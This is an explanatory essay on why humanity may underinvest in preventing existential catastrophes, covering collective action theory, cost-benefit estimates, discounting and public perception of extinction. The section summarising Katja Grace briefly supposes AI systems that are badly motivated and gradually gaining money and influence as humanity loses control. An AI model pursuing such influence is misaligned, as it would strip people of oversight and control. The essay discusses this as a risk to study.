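# Why humanity may fail to coordinate against existential risks

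## Existential risk and the problem of collective action

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Writers on the subject mostly discuss nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, alongside natural hazards such as asteroid impacts. Those who take precautions against these dangers must spend money or give up some advantage, but the added safety benefits everyone, including people not yet born. Economists and political scientists call this a collective action problem, in which a group would gain if its members acted but each member has reason not to. If that diagnosis is right, people could foresee a catastrophe, agree that preventing it was worth the sacrifice, and still not prevent it.

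### What makes a catastrophe existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that could cause the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroy most of its "potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and divides such catastrophes into extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Under both definitions, many people could survive an existential catastrophe.

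Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, even if some people survived. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord contrasts this with the Black Death. It killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide, but civilisation did not collapse, so Ord does not count it as an existential risk. Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why this distinction matters. It compares peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between the two wars. He disagreed, because only the war that kills everyone also removes all the history that would have followed.

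Economists can write the same difference into the sum they use for a society's welfare over time. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, does so in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026):

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

The sum runs from now into the indefinite future, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time t. The discount factor e^(−ρt) gives a benefit less weight the later it arrives. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A depression or an ordinary pandemic lowers c_t for some years before it recovers, whereas extinction makes every later term zero.

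In practice, it is hard to tell which disasters humanity could recover from. Ord guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war but does not claim to know. In the 2012 preprint of the same paper, Bostrom expects that survivors would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain what would stop them. Alexandrie and Eden point out in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* that Parfit's comparison assumes population returns to its old long-run level after any lesser disaster. If a war that killed 99 per cent of people left humanity permanently smaller, it would also prevent a great many future lives, and the gap Parfit saw between such a war and extinction would narrow.

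How much the lost future matters is also a moral question. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, regard the generations that would never exist as the main loss. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* concedes that many people reject the premise that their nonexistence would be an overwhelming moral loss. Whichever side is right, the collective action problem arises among people alive today, as long as one country's precautions protect the others.

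### Public goods, externalities and the size of the group

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. Russell Hardin gives the example of clean air in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. If every driver pays a little extra for a cleaner car, everybody breathes better, including any driver who did not pay. Enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others is called free riding. People are tempted to free ride more because of the incentives than because of bad character. My own payment may improve the air I breathe by a negligible amount, so I am better off keeping the money. Everyone else has the same incentive, and Hardin points out that if we all try to free ride, there will be no public good to enjoy.

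An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts, such as the cleaner air that my car gives to strangers. Leigh argues that one more unit of effort to reduce existential risk is worth more to everybody (its marginal social benefit) than to whoever supplies it (its marginal private benefit). A government that weighs only its own gain therefore stops spending too early. The danger from a new technology is also an externality, because the developer collects the profit or the strategic advantage but bears only a fraction of the danger. Much of the value of a good safeguard, however, goes to rivals and future generations. Leigh concludes that economies invest too much in dangerous capabilities and too little in defences.

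Protection from existential catastrophe is an unusually hard public good to provide because its beneficiaries are spread across countries and generations. Bostrom observes that even a large nation captures only a small portion of the value of the safety it produces. A world state would solve the problem between nations, but it might still capture only the share that goes to people now living. Future people would presumably pay enormous sums for us to take a little more care, but they have no way to offer the money.

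The standard account of why collective action is harder in larger groups is Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a warning system costs 10 and is worth 100 in total to a group that shares the benefit equally. In a group of five, each member's share is 20, so any one of them would gain by buying the system alone. In a group of fifty, each share is only 2, so nobody will buy it alone, even though the group as a whole would still come out 90 ahead. Elinor Ostrom, in *Collective action and the evolution of social norms*, quotes Olson's conclusion that, unless the group is quite small or can use coercion "or some other special device", "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". Social scientists came to call this the zero contribution thesis.

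The example assumes a benefit that shrinks as more people share it, but safety from extinction does not shrink. *Paradox of group size*, a sociological article on collective action, argues that when one person's use of a good leaves it intact for others, a larger interest group may need fewer contributors to provide it, because the group is more likely to include someone rich enough or keen enough to contribute.

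Part of Olson's argument holds despite the criticism. If 200 countries each gain 20 from every unit of safety that anyone supplies, together they should buy any unit that costs less than 4,000. But a country acting for itself will buy only units that cost less than 20. Adding countries does not reduce the amount of safety, and may well increase it, but each added country widens the gap between what countries supply and what would be best for all of them.

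### Two games that look alike

What could help depends heavily on whether people fail to cooperate because cooperating is never in their interest or because they do not trust each other. Two small games with illustrative numbers show this. In each cell, country A's payoff comes first.

In the first game, a country gives up 3 points to take a safety measure, and the measure gives each of the two countries 2 points. One measure therefore produces 4 points in total for the 3 given up.

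| Prisoner's dilemma | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not act | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B acts, A gets 1 by acting and 2 by holding out. If B does not act, A gets −1 by acting and 0 by holding out. Holding out is better by one unit either way, and B faces the same choice, so both hold out and get 0, when both could have acted and got 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Trust does not help, because A would gain by holding out even if certain that B would act.

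Now suppose the measure again costs 3 but works only if both countries take it, in which case each receives a benefit of 5. The threshold, the total effort needed to prevent the catastrophe, is then two measures.

| Coordination game | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 2, 2 | −3, 0 |
| A does not act | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B acts, A's best reply is to act too. A's only reason not to act is the risk of losing 3 by acting alone. This is a coordination game, in which each player does best by cooperating if enough others do. If A believes that B will act with probability p, acting is worth 2p − 3(1 − p) to A, which is positive when p is greater than 0.6. At 59 per cent confidence, A does not act. B may well reason the same way, and the catastrophe then happens even though both would prefer to act together to prevent it.

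Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for example through a penalty for holding out or the prospect of retaliation in future dealings. In a coordination game, credible information about what the other side is doing may be enough. Real thresholds are harder to deal with than this one because nobody knows exactly where they lie.

The physical facts also don't settle which game people are in. Many people are conditional cooperators: they contribute if they expect others to contribute. If two of them play the prisoner's dilemma above, and exploiting a partner who acts feels as bad as losing 2 units, the payoff from exploiting drops from 2 to 0. Acting becomes the best reply to a partner who acts, and the dilemma becomes a coordination game with a break-even point of one half. The size of the actor's own stake matters too. If each measure brought 4 to each country instead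 of 2, A would gain by acting even alone, so there would be no dilemma. This is a real possibility with extinction, because the actor is among the victims.

### The pessimistic argument

With these terms in hand, the case for expecting failure takes four lines.

1. Making humanity safer costs the actor now.
2. Most of the benefit goes to other people, many of whom will live later.
3. No authority can compel everyone to pay.
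4. So humanity will supply too little safety.

The claim about cost can be checked against budgets, delayed products and forgone weapons. It is weakest where a precaution pays for itself, as disease surveillance may do by catching ordinary outbreaks while monitoring for an engineered one. Testing the claim about who benefits requires an estimate of how much of the loss would fall on the actor and how much on everyone else. It also requires a moral judgment about how much weight to give unborn people. The evidence on the claim about authority includes the record of treaties, with their inspections and sanctions, and cases in which groups have enforced rules on themselves without a government above them.

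The conclusion follows from those three claims only if actors also give little weight to benefits that go to others. Olson made this assumption explicit by limiting his thesis to rational, self-interested individuals. Researchers can test it with real-money experiments, surveys and the choices of voters. If most people are conditional cooperators, they might supply the safety even if all three claims are true.

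"Too little" is also ambiguous. Economists mean less than the amount at which one more unit of safety costs as much as it is worth to everybody. A world could fall well short of that amount and survive, either because its efforts were still enough to prevent catastrophe or because it was lucky. Showing that undersupply makes catastrophe probable requires an estimate of the danger itself, and the evidence for one is thin. Leigh contrasts this with house fires, whose annual chance of about 1 in 300 is estimated from many years of data.

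### Failing to cooperate and failing to understand

A different objection is that the framing is too narrow. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, note that researchers who study the human side of these risks typically use game theory and the prisoner's dilemma. Yang and Sandberg argue that such models usually contain few agents or few types of agent, under fixed and explicit rules, and that they draw attention to group failures at the expense of what groups do better than any of their members. They would rather ask how well a group processes information scattered among its members.

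The complaint about small numbers seems weaker than the point about information, since Olson's argument was about large groups from the start. Both tables above assume that the players know the payoffs. Suppose that the two governments in the coordination game wrongly believe that joint action would bring each of them 2 instead of 5. Acting together then looks like a loss of 1, so neither acts, even though neither is free riding or distrusts the other. In Yang and Sandberg's historical examples, scientists supplied the missing knowledge, and until they did, governments had no agreed danger to bargain over. Clair Patterson built up a network concerned about lead in the environment, and atmospheric scientists discovered and documented the depletion of the ozone layer.

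Bostrom likewise lists a lack of understanding and a lack of motivation as separate obstacles, and one of his examples involves only the first. A fully reliable genie offers humanity any future it likes, and everyone agrees on which one to ask for. Even with perfect cooperation, humanity could ruin itself by choosing a future that only looks desirable.

Groups can also fail to agree on what they want. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about artificial intelligence, separates disagreements that better information might resolve from those that stem from incompatible values. For the second kind, it argues that the realistic aim is to manage the conflict. Existential risk involves both kinds. Two governments could accept the same odds of disaster but disagree over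 whether survival in a closely policed world would be a rescue or one of Ord's dystopias. No outcome would then rank highest for both, so they would have no shared gain to lose by failing to cooperate.

The collective action problem still remains, partly because understanding is itself a public good. Leigh points out that a single voter has almost nothing to gain personally from learning about existential risk, since one voter has so little influence over it. Some ignorance is therefore an indirect form of free riding. How governments act once good evidence is public gives some indication of whether the problem is ignorance or a failure to cooperate. If they change course soon afterwards, they probably lacked knowledge. If they accept the evidence and say they would gain from joint restraint, but keep waiting for one another, the problem is cooperation. But a government that would rather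 not contribute also has a motive to profess doubt, so the historical record will often not show which problem it was.

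## What prevention is worth to one country, to everyone alive and to future people

Whether spending on safety is worthwhile depends on the size of the payer and whose benefits it counts. A large country can have good reason to fund some precautions alone, even if it counts only the benefits to its own living citizens. The pessimistic argument rests on the assumption that whoever pays gets back too little to justify the spending.

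### Who would pay for a $50 billion programme

Suppose, for illustration, that a programme costs $50 billion and cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. Across 10,000 worlds like ours, the programme would save everybody in one and make no difference in the rest. On average, it would save 800,000 lives per world, which economists call the expected number of lives saved.

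Economists estimate the dollar value of saving a life from what people pay to make themselves slightly safer. If people typically pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 people together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That $10 million is called the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people pay for small reductions in risk, so it doesn't imply that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

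| Whose lives count | Expected lives saved | Value at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 billion people | 800,000 | $8 trillion |
| A country of 320 million | 32,000 | $320 billion |
| A country of 50 million | 5,000 | $50 billion |
| A country of 8 million | 800 | $8 billion |

The country of 320 million receives only 4 per cent of the benefit, but this is still more than six times the programme's cost, so it should pay for the whole programme if nobody else will. The country of 8 million would lose $42 billion by doing the same. Since the programme costs $50 billion and is worth $1,000 to each person it protects, a country needs 50 million people to break even.

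The value of prevention to a country depends on income as well as population, since poorer people can spare less for safety. If each person in another country of 320 million would pay only $100 for the same reduction in risk, the programme is worth $32 billion to that country, and the country should not pay for it alone.

Countries still have a reason to free ride when they can afford to act alone. Two rich countries of 320 million people might each come out $270 billion ahead by paying for prevention, and $320 billion ahead if the other paid instead. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because each would pay if it were sure the other wouldn't. But each would rather wait for the other to pay, and the catastrophe could happen while they wait.

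If the same programme cost $1 trillion, it would still be worth eight times that to humanity, but the country of 320 million would turn it down. Rich countries with more than a billion people between them would have to share the cost.

### Adding future people

Longtermists would add another row to the table, for the people who will never live if humanity dies out. Bostrom and Ord make this case, as do the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley break the best-known version of the argument into three claims: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will on average be good, and, other things equal, a future with more good lives in it is better.

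Suppose humanity would otherwise have a million future people for every person alive today, far fewer than the billion billion for every person who has ever lived in an estimate Leigh cites. The $50 billion programme would then save 800 billion future lives in expectation, at about six cents each. Even counting only its own descendants, the country of 8 million would save 800 million lives in expectation and should pay for the whole programme itself. If governments valued future people this way, free riding would be a much smaller obstacle to such measures.

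But the same calculation justifies almost any precaution. A measure that lowered the risk by one in a billion would save, in expectation, eight people alive today and eight million future people. Shulman and Thornley write that a government that took this seriously might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies with even a very small risk, or keep people in remote colonies, permanently cut off from everyone else and trained to rebuild civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. No democratic government could keep such a policy for long, because most voters care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist.

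### What people alive today should want to spend

Shulman and Thornley therefore leave future people out of the calculation. They use the cost-benefit rules that US agencies already apply to roads and pollution to ask whether the United States should spend more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters for the sake of its own citizens.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war into a total risk of 17 per cent over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Such an event would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion, so an average American would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance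 of dying in a car accident.

Their proposed package would run for a decade and cost less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go on biological defences, including vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment and a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. Up to $10 billion would go on nuclear measures and up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance. They assume the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit as follows.

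1. A fall of 0.1 percentage points, multiplied by five-ninths and by 330 million Americans, saves at least 181,500 expected American lives.
2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and each year's delay reduces its value by the 7 per cent rate that federal guidance sets as its upper figure, $646 billion remains.
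4. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, which comes to $517 billion.

So the package's benefits exceed its cost by more than $100 billion, even if the calculation leaves out foreigners and people born later. That estimate uses deliberately cautious inputs. With the effect they consider more likely, 0.5 percentage points, the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

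The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If it cut the risk by less than about 0.08 points, it would no longer pay for itself on the strictest count. Shulman and Thornley support the figure by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know. They judge it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand, but they don't derive this from evidence about particular measures. If Ord's estimates are right, the package only has to remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove more than half, which is much harder to believe.

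For pandemics, they have an argument that doesn't depend on these guesses. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost. A government could justify funding these measures because it expects another pandemic like COVID-19, even if it didn't consider extinction risk.

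The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner made an early version of the argument in *Catastrophe* (2004), where he held that some measures against extinction are worth their cost even to people who value only the present generation and the next one. *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) extends this to people who care only about their own communities, or only about themselves. Almost all the catastrophes Baum surveys could happen soon, so protection against them has near-term benefits. Many of the precautions have other benefits too. For example, insulating a building can save its owner money while lowering emissions. Baum concludes that people could reduce a large part of the total risk, probably most of it, without considering the far future, though he adds that nobody has yet quantified how much.

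The economist Charles Jones reaches an even larger figure for one danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone over the next decade or two. At $10 million a life, removing that risk would be worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. How much of this is worth spending depends on how well the money works. His rule for the best amount of spending, as a ratio to consumption, is

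spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. If effectiveness is only 0.01, the risk is 1 per cent and a remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption, the product of the three is 1.8 per cent. In his main scenario, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's national output would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for a decade, when future generations are given no weight. Under some combinations of assumptions, he finds that the best amount is zero, mostly where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

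*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds an even higher willingness to pay. They calculate that a planner acting for society as a whole would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption each year to avoid the existential risk from AI, even at the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But they compare a risky future with one in which a good outcome is guaranteed. No government can guarantee that, so the result is better read as an upper limit on spending than as a recommended budget.

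Even if all of these sums were several times too high, the corrected figures would still exceed actual spending. Shulman and Thornley put federal spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019. If their figures are even roughly right, free riding between countries cannot explain such a small budget, because the United States would benefit its own citizens even if it paid alone. The explanation would have to lie in domestic politics, in what voters notice and what officials gain by acting.

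### Measures that only the far future would justify

Some precautions do little for people now alive. The clearest case is a refuge, a large, well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge may be a very good way to save the human species, but it is a very expensive way to save the present generation. If one cost $10 billion and held 1,000 people, it would cost $10 million for each life saved if a catastrophe were certain, and $1 billion if the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent.

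Shulman and Thornley call such things pure longtermist goods. Baum suggests further measures that might need the far future to justify them:

- drilling around potential supervolcanoes to draw off their heat, if engineers could make that work
- keeping island nations under permanent quarantine so that a pandemic could not reach them
- abandoning a technology altogether, and with it the diseases it might have cured
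- immediate nuclear disarmament, if that made smaller wars more common

The last of these depends on the disputed claim that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace. Someone who doubts this would see disarmament as a benefit to people now alive.

Shulman and Thornley think ordinary democratic politics could fund at least refuges. They would count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of their moral commitments, as American agencies have sometimes done in other areas. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley judge enough for extensive refuges.

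They also argue that a policy based on present people's interests would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strict longtermist policy, partly because precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 per cent chance that it then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but the second one adopted would remove only a quarter of a point, because less risk remains. If governments start with the measures worth their cost to present people, the expensive ones that remain will achieve less. This is plausible for measures against the same event, but less so for refuges, which matter when everything else has failed.

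### How discounting shrinks a distant loss

Discounting divides a future loss by (1 + rate) raised to the number of years until it happens. At 5 per cent a year, a loss 100 years away is divided by about 131, and one 500 years away by about 39 billion. The table applies this to the deaths of 8 billion people.

| Annual discount rate | Weight of 8 billion deaths in 100 years | Weight of 8 billion deaths in 500 years |
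|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 billion deaths today | 55 million deaths today |
| 3% | 416 million deaths today | about 3,050 deaths today |
| 5% | 61 million deaths today | 0.2 deaths today |

At an annual discount rate of 5 per cent, one death today outweighs an extinction that kills 8 billion people five centuries from now. Leigh notes that if the same rate had been applied in Christopher Columbus's time, Columbus's life would have counted for more than the lives of everyone alive now.

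Few people would defend that conclusion, but 5 per cent is an ordinary rate for money. A dollar invested today grows, so a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. One defence of applying the same rate to lives is that a government could invest its safety budget and save more people later with the proceeds. This defence works for roads and hospitals but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to spend the proceeds.

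Surveys suggest that many people discount lives even more steeply than this. Baum cites one in which people discounted lives saved 20 years later at 25 per cent a year, and lives saved a century later at 8 per cent. At those rates, one life now counts as much as 87 lives in 20 years or about 2,200 in a hundred. Such steep discounting weakens the case for any policy that depends on concern for distant generations. It weakens the case for protecting people now alive much less, since even a 7 per cent rate only halves the value of a benefit that arrives in ten years.

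### Does greater danger make prevention less attractive?

Someone who cares equally about every generation still has one reason to discount future benefits, which is that later generations may never exist. Growiec and Prettner (2025) model this in *The Paradox of Doom*. In each period humanity dies out with probability M, and if it survives, each individual dies with probability m. A selfish person values a benefit next period at (1 − M)(1 − m) of its present worth, and doesn't care whether extinction or their own individual death would prevent them from receiving it.

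If a person values their descendants' consumption as much as their own, their own mortality doesn't affect the weight they give to future benefits, because as long as births replace deaths, somebody in the family will be there to enjoy what they save. Extinction would leave no descendants, so its risk still counts, and the weight becomes 1 − M. When this person comes to believe that the annual risk of extinction is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, a benefit 50 years away falls from 95 per cent of its full weight to 61 per cent.

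Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who accept that extinction is likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. This could be self-reinforcing, because a society that neglects safety raises the risk and then has even less reason to be patient. They allow an exception when people believe a measure will work, because those people can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. Their result comes from a model, and they don't test whether people who grow more worried about extinction save or plan less.

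The exception matters a great deal because the argument is about precautions that work. In the model, a selfish person with a 2 per cent annual chance of dying from other causes can expect about 50 more years. An added extinction risk of 1 per cent a year shortens that by about 16 years, while a risk of 0.1 per cent shortens it by a little over two, so removing the larger risk is worth much more. Greater danger lowers the weight of each future year, but it also leaves more danger to remove, and the second effect is much stronger for people who count only their own lifetimes.

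The two effects can cancel exactly for someone who counts all future centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad shows this in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model from Ord. Suppose every century of human life has the same value v, and humanity faces the same extinction risk r in each one.

1. The expected value of the world is v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ and so on, which adds up to v(1 − r)/r.
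2. Surviving the present century secures v for this century plus the expected value of those that follow. The total is v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r.
3. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by f × r.
4. The action is therefore worth f × r × v/r, which is f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. At 20 per cent, halving it raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, but the future it protects is worth only five centuries because humanity will probably not last long. At 2 per cent, halving it raises that chance by one point, but the future is worth fifty centuries.

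Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, one century of human life. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. Many who make this claim also say that the risk is very high, but he shows that in this model a higher risk doesn't make it more valuable to cut the risk by a given fraction, and makes it less valuable to cut it by a given number of percentage points. Suppose the $50 billion programme cuts this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points. If the risk is 20 per cent, that is a two-thousandth of it, worth about 18 days of human civilisation, but if the risk is 0.2 per cent, the same cut is a twentieth of it, worth five years.

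Thorstad's result limits how much the distant future can add to the value of prevention, but it doesn't undermine Shulman and Thornley's argument. The value of the present century includes the lives of everyone now alive, and a small fraction of that value can easily be worth $50 billion.

### Replies to Thorstad

Restoring the astronomical value requires changing one of the model's assumptions, and Thorstad considers several ways to do so. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when that risk is 20 per cent.

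| Assumption about the future | Value in present-day centuries |
|---|---|
| Constant value, constant risk | 0.1 |
| Each century's value grows in proportion to its number | 0.5 |
| Each century's value grows with the square of its number | 4.5 |
| Risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries | 16 |
| Risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries | 160 |
| Risk falls to 0.01% after twenty centuries | 3 |

Later centuries might well be worth more than ours, since they could hold more people with longer and better lives. That raises the value of prevention, but only modestly if the risk stays high. What we do now, such as founding an institution, could also make every later century safer. But permanently cutting each century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, would still be worth only about half a century, because humanity would face the remaining 18 per cent every century.

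The best reply is that the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a species has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If we are in such a period and it is short, getting through it secures a very long future. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long life ahead if they survive, with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might prefer to enjoy the time left.

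A fall in existential risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make prevention astronomically valuable. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues, such as patience and unity, that could bring about such a fall. Thorstad replies that several countries already hold at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so uniting the world would make existential risk at most about twenty times as important to them. In the worked example the factor is 25, because the country of 320 million holds a twenty-fifth of humanity. An increase of that size would transform most national budgets, but it is much smaller than the 2,000-fold fall in risk.

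Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) offers an economic reason. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well will put more and more of them into safety. He proves that, under certain conditions, the risk then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available but has several doubts. Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety research can also create danger. For example, someone could use a method for deflecting asteroids to steer one towards Earth.

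His other doubt is that Aschenbrenner describes what society would do if it allocated resources in the best way, whereas separate countries tend to provide too little safety. The time of perils may therefore end only if humanity gets much better at acting together. Prevention has astronomical value only if coordination is failing now and will succeed later, because anyone who is sure that it will never succeed has reason to expect a short future, and so to put less value on surviving this century.

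### Why someone who dreads extinction might still add to the risk

Individuals and firms decide whether to do things that make the world more dangerous, and an individual bears a far smaller share of the harm than a country does. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues that knowing a technology could end humanity would not reliably stop people from using it, even if they cared about humanity more than most people do.

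One of her reasons is that a person can lose little by adding to the risk compared with what they gain. She imagines someone who needs a lawyer and can hire an AI system for $100 or a human for $10,000. The client believes that such systems are badly motivated and that humanity is slowly losing control as they gain money and influence. But hiring this one AI adds very little to that process and saves the client $9,900.

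Her other example is a developer about to release the largest AI model so far. The developer thinks that models will become an existential threat at some size, and that there is a 1 per cent chance this model will be the first dangerous one. Calling off the project would badly damage the developer's career. The developer values humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as that career. At a 1 per cent risk, giving up a whole career would make sense only for someone who valued humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as the career.

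The value of a statistical life shows how large the gap is between the developer's own cost and the cost to everyone. At $10 million a life, a 1 per cent chance of death costs the developer $100,000, so taking that chance for a job worth several million would be rational. The same risk to all 8 billion people costs $800 trillion. Even a fairly generous developer could reach the same decision as a selfish one, since hardly anyone would give strangers enough weight to close a gap of that size.

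Another reason, Grace says, is that others may do the same thing anyway. Suppose the developer thinks someone else is 90 per cent likely to release an equally dangerous model within months. Holding back then lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the personal cost of going ahead falls from $100,000 to $10,000. If many developers think this way, all of them may release systems that none would have released if the choice had been theirs alone.

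Grace argues from incentives and doesn't offer data on how developers behave. Her argument is most convincing when the harm is uncertain or decades away, because the person who takes the risk can enjoy the benefits in the meantime. She thinks both conditions will often hold for AI. The argument would be much weaker for a system that seemed likely to kill its owner within a week.

A government has more at stake than any developer. If the government of 320 million people counted only its own citizens, it would value that 1 per cent risk as a loss of $32 trillion, and would have a selfish reason to forbid the release. But if it expected a foreign developer to release an equally dangerous model anyway, a ban would deprive the country of the benefits and still leave its citizens exposed to most of the danger.

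## How people judge extinction and what voters reward

The American lives saved by Shulman and Thornley's package might alone justify its cost, but elected officials need votes. They may not fund such a measure if voters misjudge the size of the danger or never hear that anyone did something about it. Researchers have studied both possibilities, mostly for disasters far smaller than extinction.

### Scope insensitivity

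In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average offer was $80 among people told this would save 2,000 birds a year, $78 among those told 20,000 and $88 among those told 200,000. This is an example of scope insensitivity, in which people's concern barely changes even when the number of victims changes enormously. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and base their offer on how that image makes them feel, which is much the same whatever the number.

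Suppose each voter would pay $50 in tax for protection against a disaster that threatens 8 million people, and $55 for protection against one that threatens 8 billion. A government that followed their wishes would spend only 10 per cent more on the disaster that threatens a thousand times as many people.

The bird study is an extreme case, though. The economist Michael Hanemann objected that the questionnaire also described the birds as a share of their population, and even the largest number was only about 2 per cent. Respondents could reasonably have treated all three losses as small. Richard Carson's 1997 literature review found that people offered more for larger benefits in most surveys that tested for it. But offering somewhat more still falls far short of offering in proportion, and extinction is thousands or millions of times larger than ordinary disasters.

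### Do people find extinction uniquely bad?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted Parfit's thought experiment about the two wars to test whether the public sees extinction as different in kind from smaller disasters. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills 100 per cent. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to 100.

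The step from no deaths to 80 per cent of people dying adds four times as many deaths as the step from 80 to 100 per cent, so someone who counts only the dead should judge it worse. Someone thinking mainly about the lost future should pick the second step instead, and Schubert and colleagues describe that person as finding extinction uniquely bad. The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain, and then 855 in the United States, to different versions of the question.

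| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

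With no prompt, about four in five people thought the larger step was the one that killed most of humanity. The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to reduce the influence of immediate suffering, and more people gave weight to the loss of the species, although the sterilisation result in the United States could be due to chance. Just mentioning the long-term consequences doubled the share who gave weight to that loss in both countries, so many people evidently hadn't been thinking about those consequences.

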